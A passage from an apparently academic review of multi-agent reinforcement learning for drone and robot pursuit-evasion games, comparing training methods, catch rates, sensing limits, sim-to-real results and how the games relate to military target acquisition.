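One remedy is to keep old opponents and go on training against them. In fictitious self-play, each new policy learns to beat an even mixture of all the opponent's earlier policies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture converges to an equilibrium. But as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out, the learner wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time. For AlphaStar they introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours the opponents that still cause trouble. For a team of pursuers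 it works like this:

1. Save a frozen copy of the evader from time to time and add it to a pool.
2. Play the current pursuers against every frozen evader j and record their score xⱼ, from 0 (they always fail) to 1 (they always succeed).
3. Give each evader the weight (1 − xⱼ)², and divide by the sum of the weights to get the probability of meeting it.
4. Train the pursuers against evaders drawn with these probabilities.
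5. Measure the scores again and repeat. Train the evader in the same way against a pool of frozen pursuers.

Suppose the pool holds four evaders, and the newest is the hardest to catch. The last column is for a common variant in which the pursuer faces the newest evader in half of all episodes and an evader drawn from the pool in the rest.

| Evader | Pursuers' score | Weight | Even mixture | Prioritised | Half newest, half prioritised |
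|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 25% | 1% | 0.5% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.09 | 25% | 9% | 4.5% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| D (newest) | 0.2 | 0.64 | 25% | 65% | 82% |

Squaring strengthens the preference; without it, D's share in the prioritised column would be 47%. If the pursuers forget how to catch A and their score against it drops to 0.3, the method corrects for this by raising A's share from 1% to 33%.

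This correction works only if each kind of opponent has its own score. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave one shared score to three scripted evaders, which hovered, circled or flew figures of eight. Success against the moving evaders lowered the priority of all three, and the pursuers became worse at catching a hovering drone. They recovered the skill in runs where the hovering evader had its own score.

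It is not settled how much a pool of past opponents helps. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues pitted one pursuer against one evader and scored each training method by the lower of its success rates in the two roles, against opponents trained by the other methods. Prioritised sampling from the pool averaged 0.59, even sampling 0.40, and training against the latest opponent 0.27. In *AgilePE*, by contrast, training against the latest opponent gave the best average in both roles after equal amounts of practice. *AgilePE* compared only two training runs per method, and the tasks differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Training against old opponents also leaves less time for the current one, and a short training run may end before forgetting does much harm.

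AlphaStar's results suggest a reason to combine the two approaches. In a simplified test, agents trained only against the latest opponent reached a rating of 1519, those trained only with prioritised sampling reached 1273, and those trained with a half-and-half mixture reached 1540. Although the first and last ratings are almost equal, the agents' worst win rate against their own earlier versions averaged 46% when trained only against the latest opponent and 71% when trained with the mixture.

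The convergence proof assumes an even mixture of policies and exact best replies, but training finds only approximate best replies. The proof also applies only to the mixture of all the policies produced during training, whereas laboratories normally keep just the last network.

### Three drones with nets

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) applies the half-and-half variant to a team. Three simulated drones, each with a rigid circular net mounted below it, have ten seconds to catch a fourth that can manoeuvre just as well. The pursuers share one network, trained with MAPPO, and every network controls thrust and rotation directly. The two sides take turns training against frozen opponents. When the side in training scores above a threshold against the whole pool, the program saves a copy and switches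 to the other side. Each side trained for 5 billion steps.

The score that sets the priorities is higher for faster catches. A catch after 3 of the 10 seconds scores 0.7, while a timeout or a crash by the pursuers scores 0. If the evader crashes, the pursuers score 1, so the method rarely picks evaders that keep crashing, from which pursuers would learn little.

Gavin and Bronz then played every kind of pursuer against every kind of evader for 10,000 episodes. The scripted evader in the table flies away from pursuers and walls, while the learned evader trained with the pool. A crash by either side ends the episode, and the remaining episodes ended in escape.

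| Pursuers | Scripted evader: caught | Scripted evader: crash | Learned evader: caught | Learned evader: crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasers that avoid walls and each other | 50.9% | 31.4% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Proportional navigation with the same avoidance | 71.9% | 27.9% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Trained against the scripted evader only | 65.2% | 29.1% | 3.5% | 84.6% |
| Trained against the latest evader only | 69.3% | 21.7% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
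| Trained with the pool, velocity commands | 59.0% | 23.8% | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained with the pool, direct control | 88.1% | 11.8% | 88.4% | 8.2% |

Removing the pool cut the catch rate against the learned evader from 88.4% to 22.5%. Keeping the pool but letting the pursuers command only velocities cut the rate to 17.7%, so the pool was not enough by itself.

Gavin and Bronz attribute the failures of the other learned pursuers to overfitting to their training opponents, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Overfitted pursuers should still excel against the opponents they trained with, yet the pursuers trained only against the scripted evader caught it less often than the pool-trained pursuers did. Pursuers trained against the latest evader caught the evader from their own training in 50.9% of episodes, while the pool-trained pursuers caught that same evader in 93.3%. Training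 against the pool seems to have made the pursuers better overall, not just more versatile. As with the Army evader, though, another training run might give different results.

The pursuers usually made a series of quick attempts to catch the evader. One drone sped up and tried to net it while the other two approached more slowly, ready to try again if the first missed. They seldom surrounded the evader. Gavin and Bronz suggest that the pursuers kept attacking directly because this had worked well against the clumsy evaders of early training, or that the evader's small flying area made encirclement unnecessary. The rewards may also have discouraged encirclement. A collision between pursuers ends the episode with a penalty as large as the reward for a catch, and closing in from all sides brings three drones to the same place at once.

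The paper describes these attempts as coordinated, but it doesn't measure whether the pursuers react to one another. The pursuers' network is fixed during play, so although the paper says they "adapt their strategy" after a miss, they don't learn from it.

### Hugging the walls

During training, the evader soon learned that it was safest near the arena's walls. A pursuer's penalty for leaving the arena is three times its reward for a catch, so pursuers kept away from the walls. Staying near them is a sensible strategy under the game's rules, but it has little to do with escaping drones in open air, where there are no walls or penalties for crossing a boundary.

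Gavin and Bronz responded by penalising only the evader for entering a buffer zone along each wall. This confined it to a central space of 12 by 12 by 6 metres in an arena of 32 by 32 by 16 metres, about 5% of the volume. The pursuers then learned to exploit the new rule by splitting up, pushing the evader towards the edge of the central space and catching it as it turned back.

The fix therefore replaced one artificial feature with another, an inner boundary that exists only in the evader's reward and that a real intruder would fly straight through. Gavin and Bronz acknowledge that this restriction affects behaviour and limits the practical relevance of their results. Nobody knows how much of the 88.4% depends on it, but one could find out by testing the same pursuers against an evader trained without the penalty in a much larger arena.

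### Evaders that make pursuers collide

Gavin and Bronz give neither side a reward when the other crashes, because they want to see pursuit and evasion rather than tricks that force an opponent into the ground. *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study by Llanes, Williams and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Sandia National Laboratories, aims to produce such tricks. A team of evaders tries to reach a goal defended by an equal number of pursuers. The pursuers have more powerful controls, so a lone evader rarely gets through, but two pursuers that come within 0.2 metres of each other are both eliminated.

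Only the evaders learn. Each pursuer follows a script, either a version of the chaser or proportional navigation with a correction for the evader's acceleration. It knows the position and motion of its assigned evader but nothing about its teammates. The evaders observe everyone, including which pursuer is after which evader. The table shows the share of evaders that reached the goal:

| How the evaders trained | 2 v 2, chasers | 2 v 2, navigation | 4 v 4, chasers | 4 v 4, navigation |
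|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pursuers | 14% | 11% | 6% | 8% |
| One against one | 23% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| As a full team | 96.5% | 94% | 86% | 54% |

With no pursuers present, 99% of the evaders in two-drone teams reached the goal, and adding pursuers barely lowered that rate. Pairs of evaders steered their pursuers into each other as fast as they could. Teams of four circled the pursuers in small clusters until the pursuers bunched up and collided. The comparison with one-against-one training supports the view that causing collisions takes a team, since an evader that trains alone never meets two pursuers that could collide.

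Llanes and colleagues gave the evaders 10 points for a collision between pursuers in the smaller game and 20 in the larger one, along with 30 for each evader that reached the goal. The evaders learned how to cause collisions, but the researchers had built the incentive to do so into the reward.

The results reflect the weakness of these pursuers more than the strength of the evaders. The pursuers couldn't see their teammates to avoid them, and because they were scripted, they couldn't learn from their losses. Gavin and Bronz's pursuers observed one another and learned to stay apart. If both sides had learned in Llanes and colleagues' game, the pursuers would probably have closed this loophole fairly soon, and the evaders would have had to find another.

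### Strong, or only good against familiar opponents?

A high score can mean that a policy is strong or that its opponents are weak in a way it has learned to exploit. Game theorists separate the two by asking how much a player could gain by changing its policy while everyone else's stays the same. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines exploitability as the average of these gains over all n players:

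Expl = (1/n) Σ Δᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the most that player i could gain. It is zero at an equilibrium. In the example of the three tactics, take a pursuer that always waits and an evader that always circles. The pursuer can't improve on its 90%, but the evader could cut the catch rate to 10% by running straight, a gain of 0.8. The exploitability is therefore 0.4.

The most common test, a win rate against a pool of opponents, can fail to reveal that a pursuer is exploitable. Against an equal mix of evaders that run straight, double back and circle, a pursuer that always waits makes a catch 50% of the time, and so does the equilibrium pursuer. The difference shows only against an evader that knows to exploit the waiting. The same thing happens in much larger games. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a competitive Pokémon agent that was competitive against fixed opponents but did worse against one that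 knew its strategy at every decision.

Gavin and Bronz's table is a test of this kind, though a fairly demanding one, because the pool-trained pursuers faced five different evaders and caught them between 77% and 93% of the time. It doesn't include an evader trained from scratch against the finished pursuers. *NashPG* (2025) uses such newly trained exploiters for games too large to solve, and adds direct matches between methods. An exploiter's success proves that a weakness exists, but its failure is much weaker evidence that there is none, since it may have needed more training or a different algorithm.

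People can also act as exploiters if they have time to learn. AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches didn't directly measure how well it would resist exploitation in repeated play. Any frozen pursuer may likewise be open to exploitation if it meets the same evader more than once.

In small games, a computer can work out the equilibrium exactly. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) studies pursuit on networks of points, where each agent moves along one link per turn and the evader tries to reach an exit. With two pursuers and one evader, the exact solution took about a minute on a grid of 49 points and six and a half hours on a map of 200 points. The full games, with more pursuers and up to 14 billion positions, were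 too large to solve exactly. In these games, the paper's program searches a few moves ahead during play and uses the exact solutions of the smaller games to judge the positions it reaches. The program plans during play but doesn't learn, because it doesn't update its policy from one chase to the next.

The table compares one of the program's two variants with two learned teams of pursuers, first against evaders that took a shortest path to an exit, as in the learned teams' training, and then against evaders that took the most damaging of all possible paths. A perfect score is 1.

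| Pursuers | 200-point map: shortest paths | 200-point map: worst path | Atlanta map: shortest paths | Atlanta map: worst path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-PSRO, trained with a growing pool | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| NSGZero, learned search | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Search with exact small-game solutions | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On the Atlanta map, NSGZero caught every evader it had trained against but failed when the evader took the worst-case path. MT-PSRO shows that training against a pool of evaders doesn't prepare pursuers for unfamiliar ones if every evader in the pool behaves alike. Even the worst-path test is slightly too easy, because the evader chooses its route in advance and can't react to the pursuers.

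On a harder 49-point grid, the search program's worst score was only 0.46. Without the equilibrium of the full game, one can't tell whether the pursuers played badly or started from a nearly hopeless position. The main advantage of an exact solution over an exploiter is that it gives the best score anyone could guarantee. A laboratory could train its usual algorithm on the two-pursuer version of a small grid and measure how far it falls short of that score. This would test the algorithm but not a policy trained for continuous flight. For continuous games, *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to approximate the solution in problems with up to 80 dimensions, but the approximation also needs checking.

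A levelled-off learning curve is weak evidence that the two sides have reached an equilibrium, though researchers sometimes treat it as a sign of one. In the cycle of three tactics, the catch rate alternates between 90% after the pursuer learns and 10% after the evader does. Averaged over a few rounds, the curve is flat at 50%, which is the value of the game, even though neither side ever plays its equilibrium strategy. A curve can also level off because both sides improve at the same rate, or because both have stopped exploring.

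A more informative curve would show how much a newly trained opponent can gain at each stage. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained fresh opponents against saved versions of a program that plays Liar's Poker and found the later versions harder to exploit. Even then, a single high exploitability value doesn't mean training has stalled. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) looked for self-play runs that had become stuck at an exploitable strategy, using a simple form of poker and six small matrix games in which exploitability can be computed exactly. No run met its criteria for being stuck.

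## Adding real vehicles, limited sensing and obstacles

In Sharma and colleagues' game, learned pursuers made far more contacts than interceptors, and interceptors made more than chasers. The players were discs that could accelerate in any direction across an empty square, and they received everyone's exact position without delay. Other researchers have removed these simplifications, usually one or two at a time, and have not always found the same ranking.

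### From discs to drones

A quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, because its rotors push along its own vertical axis, and a steep tilt leaves less thrust to hold it up. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, by Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, models these effects, along with air drag, motor speeds and transmission delays. The task is Gavin and Bronz's net-catching game with one pursuer instead of three, and the learned policies again control thrust and rotation directly.

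The scripted pursuers used either pure pursuit, which is the chaser's rule, or fast-response proportional navigation, a multirotor version of proportional navigation. A conventional flight controller turned their commands into thrust and rotation. Each pursuer faced a hovering evader, a scripted evader that moved away from the pursuer and the walls, and a learned evader. Every pairing played 10,000 episodes in each of two arenas, which measured 8 by 8 by 5 metres and 40 by 40 by 14 metres. The learned drones trained separately for each arena. In the table, an episode without a catch counts as 10 seconds.

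| Arena and pursuer | Hovering evader: caught | Scripted moving evader: caught | Learned evader: caught | Learned evader: pursuer crashed | Learned evader: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, pure pursuit | 96.4% | 19.5% | 58.3% | 39.3% | 5.29 s |
| Small, proportional navigation | 97.4% | 19.6% | 37.7% | 59.8% | 6.88 s |
| Small, learned | 90.7% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 14.2% | 3.78 s |
| Large, pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% | 73.5% | 8.32 s |
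| Large, proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% | 27.1% | 6.72 s |
| Large, learned | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% | 17.2% | 6.62 s |

Against the learned evader, the learned pursuer came first in both arenas, as it had in the Army's game. Of the two scripted pursuers, proportional navigation kept its advantage over pure pursuit in the large arena, but pure pursuit did better in the small one.

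The scripts mostly failed by crashing. In the small arena, the learned evader survived until time ran out in fewer than 1% of episodes against either script. Neither script accounts for the arena's boundaries, whereas the learned pursuer trained with a penalty for hitting them. Much of the learned pursuer's lead in the small arena may come from avoiding walls, and a script with wall avoidance, like those Gavin and Bronz used in their three-drone study, would have made a fairer comparison.

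In the large arena, the mean times for the learned pursuer and proportional navigation are almost equal, but failures, recorded as 10 seconds, make up more of the mean for proportional navigation. Without them, successful catches took an average of about 4.9 seconds for the learned pursuer and 3.3 seconds for proportional navigation, though proportional navigation may have caught only the easier evaders.

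The biggest reversal came against the easiest target, a hovering drone. In the large arena, the learned pursuer caught it in only 20.7% of episodes, and 74% ended with time running out. Weighting the three evaders equally, the learned pursuer had the lowest average catch rate in that arena, at 40%, compared with 47% for pure pursuit and 72% for proportional navigation. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz attribute the poor result against the hovering drone to overfitting, since the evader in training was always trying to escape. They add that a pursuer without memory can't tell that its target is stationary, which isn't quite right. The policy observes the evader's relative velocity and its own, so it can tell that the evader is still, but not that it has been still for several seconds and will probably stay there.

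In the paper, both drones always know each other's position and velocity, and "[t]arget detection, state estimation, and trajectory prediction are not addressed."

### Losing sight of the evader

*Learning to Play Pursuit-Evasion with Dynamic and Sensor Constraints* (Gonultas and Isler, 2024) removed the pursuer's constant view of the evader. This is the car-robot project that selected its agents by testing saved copies against 64 opponents. The pursuer is a simulated car with limited steering and acceleration, in an empty 20-by-20-metre area. It can see the evader only inside a 90-degree wedge 7.5 metres long, which covers at most 11% of the area. When the evader is outside the wedge, zeros replace its position and velocity in the pursuer's observation. The evader's view is also restricted, but it can accelerate in any direction.

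Both sides trained with MADDPG for 15,000 episodes. A pursuer that starts with such a narrow view may never find the evader and so never learn what earns a reward. Gonultas and Isler therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks. The pursuer could at first see 10 metres in every direction, and its view shrank steadily to the final wedge over the first quarter of training.

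The scripted pursuer chased the evader when it could see it. After losing sight of it, the pursuer turned as sharply as it could for 25 time steps, and if it had not yet seen the evader, it drove at random. One scripted evader moved at random, another ("greedy") fled when it saw the pursuer, and a third ("rash") hid in a corner until it saw the pursuer and then fled toward another corner. Each pairing played 250 episodes, and times are given as fractions of the maximum episode length.

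| Evader | Chaser: caught | Learned pursuer: caught | Chaser: mean time | Learned pursuer: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77% | 96% | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Greedy | 30% | 63% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Rash | 33% | 62% | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Learned | 1% | 58% | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The learned pursuer beat the chaser against every evader, so that part of the ranking held, but the experiment did not include an interceptor. It's also hard to say what the learned pursuer did better. The chaser searched by spinning and wandering, which is a poor method, and it might have narrowed the gap by driving to where it last saw the evader.

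The learned evader's advantage is less certain. The learned pursuer caught the learned evader in 58% of episodes, compared with 63% for the greedy evader and 62% for the rash one, a difference that could be due to chance over 250 episodes. Gonultas and Isler observed that the learned evader tended to hide near corners and moved only when the pursuer came looking for it. This sometimes trapped it, even when it was clearly more agile than the pursuer. Hiding would be useless in the Army's game, because every pursuer always knows where the evader is.

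A pursuer that has lost the evader can also reason about where it might have gone. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *R2PS*, do this for two pursuers on street maps that they reduce to networks of points. The pursuers know where the evader starts, but afterwards see it only within two links of one of them. At each step they update a list of its possible positions:

- If a pursuer sees the evader, the list shrinks to that one point.
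- If nobody sees it, the list grows to include every neighbouring point, and the pursuers then cross off all the points they can see to be empty.

On an open grid, the list would grow from 1 point to 5, 13 and 25 over the first three steps without a sighting if the pursuers crossed nothing off. The pursuers also assign each point a probability, assuming that the evader moves at random. They then choose the move with the lowest expected time to capture, using a table of exact solutions to the game in which everyone sees everything.

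Lu and colleagues tested this on ten maps against an evader that saw the whole map and knew the pursuers' next move before making its own. The pursuers had poor sight but a good strategy, and they caught the evader in 36% to 94% of episodes, depending on the map. Two chasers that could always see the evader and took the shortest path to it did worse on every map, catching it in 0% to 29% of episodes. Better sight improved the pursuers' success rate, which reached 100% once they could see more than five links.

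Computing the table of exact solutions for two pursuers on a map of 1,000 points takes over two minutes, which is too slow if streets open and close during the chase. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 300 other maps. The network chooses a move in under a hundredth of a second. It also beat the chasers on all ten test maps, and it did better than the method based on exact solutions on seven of them and worse on three.

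Those scores came against an evader that plays optimally when both sides see everything, so it doesn't try to exploit the pursuers' blind spots. When Lu and colleagues trained a new evader against the finished network, the catch rate fell from 95% to 27% on the map of Times Square and from 95% to 31% around the Sydney Opera House. Testing against an opponent from the full-information game may therefore miss weaknesses that limited sight creates.

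Other recent work replaces coordinates with sensor data. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several drones to act directly on readings from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, give a simulated drone 64-by-64-pixel camera images. The evader often leaves the frame, and in one arena it can disappear behind a wall, so the policy has a memory that carries information from one image to the next. The simulator also supplies a mask that marks exactly which pixels belong to the evader, so the pursuer has to keep track of the evader but doesn't have to recognise it. The experiment compares four ways of training the same kind of learned pursuer,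 so it doesn't show how chasers, interceptors and learned policies rank against each other.

Li, Feng and Zhang (2026), in *Safe Cooperative Decision-Making for Multi-UAV Pursuit–Evasion Games via Opponent Intent Inference*, add sensor noise and obstacles that block the view. Their pursuers use the last few sightings to estimate what the evader is trying to do and where it is heading, and keep a larger safety margin when that estimate is more uncertain. In simulation, this reduced pursuer losses by 22–25% and raised the overall return by 5–7% compared with the strongest alternative. The drones are still modelled as points that accelerate freely in two dimensions, whereas Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz used more realistic vehicles but simpler sensing.

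### Acting on old information

Sensors, radio links and motors all take time. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes a constant observation delay τ as

oₜ = sₜ₋τ,

which means that the agent's observation o at time t is the state s as it was τ earlier. An evader moving at speed v can travel up to vτ in that time. In the published version of the Army's game, a delay of a single time step would let the evader move 0.13, slightly more than the 0.125 at which a pursuer makes contact. A pursuer could arrive exactly where it last saw the evader and still miss.

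Real drones face errors of similar size. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues train their drones with a delay of 20 milliseconds between choosing an action and carrying it out. The fastest evader that their pursuers caught in recorded flights reached 3.31 metres per second. At that speed, an evader moves 6.6 centimetres during the delay, compared with a capture radius of 10 centimetres in their simulator.

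R2PS includes a test that comes close to isolating the effect of old information. Lu and colleagues let the pursuers update their beliefs about the evader's position only every second or third step. Against the evader trained to exploit them, the average catch rate over the ten maps fell from 50% to 30% with updates every second step and to about 21% with updates every third. The test used only the learned pursuers, so it doesn't show whether delay would change how they rank against scripted ones. In principle, an interceptor with a known delay can correct for it by projecting the evader's path a little further, which a chaser doesn't do, but the correction fails when the evader turns.

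### Obstacles

An obstacle can stop a chaser if it lies on the straight line to the evader. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect for three simulated drones chasing an evader that is 30% faster. All four fly in a small cylindrical arena with upright columns. The pursuers lose sight of the evader only when columns block the view of all three, because any pursuer that sees the evader relays its position to the others. The evader follows a script that steers it away from pursuers, columns and walls.

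The researchers' own method, OPEN, extends MAPPO with a network that predicts the evader's path from recent sightings. It also generates training layouts and concentrates on those where the pursuers succeed between 50% and 90% of the time. The table gives catch rates over 300 episodes. Only the first two layouts resemble those used in training.

| Layout | Simple chase | Chase allowing for inertia and delay | Potential field | MAPPO | OPEN |
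|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 98.7% |
| Narrow gap | 21.3% | 21.9% | 25.3% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Evader hidden at start | 27.7% | 14.5% | 31.4% | 78.3% | 100% |
| Three escape routes | 73.3% | 0.9% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 100% |

With the wall in the way, the learned pursuers far outperformed the scripted chasers. With three escape routes, however, the simple chase beat plain MAPPO, whose results varied widely across its three training runs. Learning alone didn't always produce a better pursuer than the scripts on an unfamiliar layout, but learned pursuers that also used prediction and better-chosen training layouts beat the scripts in all four tests. The scripts were at a disadvantage because they treat a drone as a point and command its velocity, while the learned policies control thrust and rotation.

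Obstacles can help pursuers too, since a wall blocks an escape route without anyone having to guard it. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AMBUSH*, build a strategy on this:

1. The program finds the gaps between obstacles and the corners where a pursuer could hide.
2. It lists ways to assign the pursuers either to guard gaps and drive the evader, or to lie in wait.
3. It simulates the assignments against an imaginary evader that wanders at random, and chooses the one with the best results. A neural network speeds this up by picking out promising assignments and estimating their outcomes.
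4. It plans again if the evader breaks out, if all the pursuers are in place much too early, or if too much time passes.

The method guarantees capture if there are no more gaps than pursuers, the evader is already inside the enclosure, and the pursuers' capture range is at least half the width of the widest gap. Most of the experiments used a range of 0.4 metres, which allows gaps of up to 0.8 metres. If any of these conditions isn't met, success depends on what the evader does.

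Three pursuers chased an evader 60% faster than they were on three 10-by-10-metre maps. The methods compared included learned pursuers and a script that switches between surrounding the evader and chasing it directly. A failure to catch the evader counts as a time of 30 seconds.

| Map | Surround-and-chase script | Learned pursuers | AMBUSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular obstacles | 100%, 10.3 s | 100%, 8.6 s | 100%, 6.7 s |
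| Polygonal obstacles | 40%, 25.9 s | 100%, 12.8 s | 100%, 9.7 s |
| Irregular obstacles | 20%, 25.8 s | 20%, 23.5 s | 100%, 17.0 s |

Each figure comes from only five trials, so 20% is a single catch. The learned pursuers did at least as well as the script on every map, but they lost their advantage in catch rate on the third, which was not used in training. The planner held up better there, probably because it calculates the consequences of each assignment on the current map. It may also work with fewer pursuers than are needed on open ground. By Fang and colleagues' formula, it takes five pursuers to cover every heading of an evader with this speed advantage on an open plane. In a further set of trials, *AMBUSH* reports five catches out of five with only two pursuers.

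That result depends on the information each side has. The pursuers know the whole map and the evader's position at all times, while the evader sees a pursuer only when nothing blocks its view. When people controlled the evader with this restricted view, the pursuers caught it in 60% of trials. When people could see the whole map, the capture rate was 40% for an evader 20% faster than the pursuers, 20% for one 60% faster, and zero for one twice as fast. The evader in the Army's game sees everything, so an ambush would not work on it.

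### From simulation to hardware

Chen and colleagues give the clearest example of a policy that worked in simulation and failed on real drones. Their first version caught the evader in simulation on all four layouts. On real quadcopters it failed on all four, because its abrupt commands made the drones unstable and they crashed. The researchers then continued training with an extra reward,

exp(−|aₜ − aₜ₋₁|),

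which is largest when the new command a is the same as the previous one. The resulting policy caught the evader in real flights on every layout, in an average of 320 to 442 time steps, compared with 259 to 478 for the first version in simulation. The timing of the extra reward mattered. When it was present from the start, the drones learned to stay still, since a drone that never changes its commands collects the full reward for smoothness.

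Only the pursuers were real in those flights, as in the flights by Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, where a quadcopter chased a simulated evader inside an 8-metre arena. A motion-capture system, which tracks markers with cameras around the room, measured the pursuer's position 200 times a second. A computer on the ground ran the policies and sent commands by radio. The pursuer flew for 28 seconds without crashing or leaving the arena and made seven catches. The researchers identified the catches afterwards from the flight logs.

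The flight showed that a policy trained entirely in simulation can control a real drone through fast manoeuvres without further training. There was no second drone to run into or to disturb the air, so the flight didn't demonstrate a physical capture. The published flight results also include no scripted pursuer for comparison, so they don't test the ranking.

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz also compared each measured movement with the simulator's prediction for the next hundredth of a second. The typical horizontal error was 9 millimetres in position and 0.07 metres per second in velocity. Over a hundredth of a second, that velocity error corresponds to an unexplained acceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of gravity, though measurement noise may account for part of it. The researchers acknowledge that their policies remain sensitive to differences between the simulated drone and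 the real one, and suggest randomly varying the drone's properties during training.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew two real drones of about 40 grams each. Over 42 flights, they tested learned pursuers and evaders against each other and against scripted and manually controlled opponents. A pursuer made a catch by coming close enough to the evader, without using a net or any other device.

*AgilePE* compares flight and simulation more closely. It measured how each drone responded to commands, using about 50 manually flown trajectories, and built delays of 45 milliseconds for thrust and 30 for rotation into the simulator. In ten flights with both drones real and both policies running on board, the pursuer kept the evader in view 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% in simulations from the same starting positions.

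Results in simulation and reality matched more closely than the vehicles' flight performance did. Near the top of its speed range, the evader was 16% slower in reality than in simulation and the pursuer 10% slower, so the two errors may have partly cancelled out. Results also varied about three times as much between real flights as between simulated episodes. The researchers had chosen this pair of policies after testing several in real flights, and others might not have transferred as well.

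Limited sensing was the main feature of Gonultas and Isler's simulated game, but their experiment with real cars didn't test it. A learned pursuer drove a car against a smaller one controlled by a person. The test area was too small for a restricted view to matter, so the pursuer received the evader's full position from motion capture. AgilePE keeps the restriction in drone flights by withholding the evader's position whenever the evader is outside the pursuer's field of view. That position also comes from motion capture, so the pursuing drone has to keep the evader in view but doesn't have to detect it in an image.

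## Target acquisition and the part of it the game represents

In nearly every experiment so far, a simulator or motion-capture system gave the pursuers the evader's position, and the arena contained nothing they could mistake for the evader. Military forces have to obtain this information through target acquisition, which US joint doctrine defines as the detection, identification and location of a target in enough detail for a force to act on it effectively. The US Army's field manual *Army Targeting* (2023) defines a target as an entity or object that "performs a function for the threat" and that a force might engage or otherwise act on. A truck's position and speed are therefore not enough to identify it as a target, because they don't reveal whether it is carrying ammunition to the enemy or vegetables to a market.

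### Six stages, and where the game begins

Sharma and colleagues list six stages of target acquisition, taken from a 1999 Army gunnery manual for light cavalry. The table compares these stages with the standard three-against-one game.

| Stage | What it involves | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Watching an area systematically for signs of a target | No counterpart, because nothing is hidden |
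| Detection | Noticing an object that may matter | Assumed solved: every observation includes the evader |
| Location | Working out where the object is | Assumed solved: pursuers receive its exact relative position |
| Identification | Recognising what it is, or at least whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral | Assumed solved: the evader's data always fill the same places in the observation |
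| Classification | Ranking targets by how dangerous they are | No counterpart, because there is one evader and it is harmless |
| Confirmation | Checking once more, just before firing, that the target is hostile | No counterpart: a contact scores at once, and pursuers have no reason to hold back |

The pursuers therefore don't have to solve any of the six stages. The game covers what comes afterwards, which is tracking, interception and engagement. Tracking means keeping a target's position up to date, which the simulator does. Interception means moving to meet the target, which the pursuers do. Engagement means acting on the target, for instance by firing at it or jamming its radio, and the game reduces this to a touch. The pursuers mostly have to reach a target that someone has already found and stay in contact with it.

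These activities overlap in practice, but success in one doesn't imply success in another. The U.S. Army manual gives examples from the search for individuals who hide among civilians, which may take days or weeks. Intercepted signals can locate a person without revealing who it is, and video from an aircraft can track someone without identifying them. For targets that turn up too late for normal planning, the manual describes a faster process: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The pursuit game starts at the tracking step and skips the targeting step, in which people decide whether and how to act.

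### The claim of shared goals

Sharma and colleagues justify their title by stating that the game "shares task goals" with target acquisition. Their reason is that the game requires knowledge of the evader's location and is therefore aligned with the Army's task. Written out in full, the argument needs a premise that they leave unstated:

1. Target acquisition requires knowledge of the target's location.
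2. The pursuit game requires knowledge of the evader's location.
3. Two tasks that require the same knowledge share goals.
4. The pursuit game and target acquisition therefore share goals.

The third premise is false, because a courier needs to know where the recipient is, but delivering a parcel isn't a form of target acquisition. The word "requires" also changes meaning between the first two premises. People who acquire a target have to find its location, whereas the game's pursuers receive it at every step and only have to use it.

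A much better argument starts from an example in the same paper, in which ground robots pursue another robot and try to maintain knowledge of its position:

1. A force often has to keep hold of a moving target's position until it has finished acting on it.
2. Sensors have limited range, so some of them must move with the target.
3. If the target can outrun each of them, several must work together.
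4. The game rewards a team for staying close to a faster evader.
5. A team that plays well has therefore learned something that target acquisition needs.

The first premise has good support. According to the U.S. Army manual, tracking often continues until the force has assessed the results of its action. The Army also wants machines to follow targets. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes small drones that search an area on their own, detect possible targets, and then track and follow the important ones. A squad leader who tried the system at an exercise in California praised how it circled people and tracked them as they moved.

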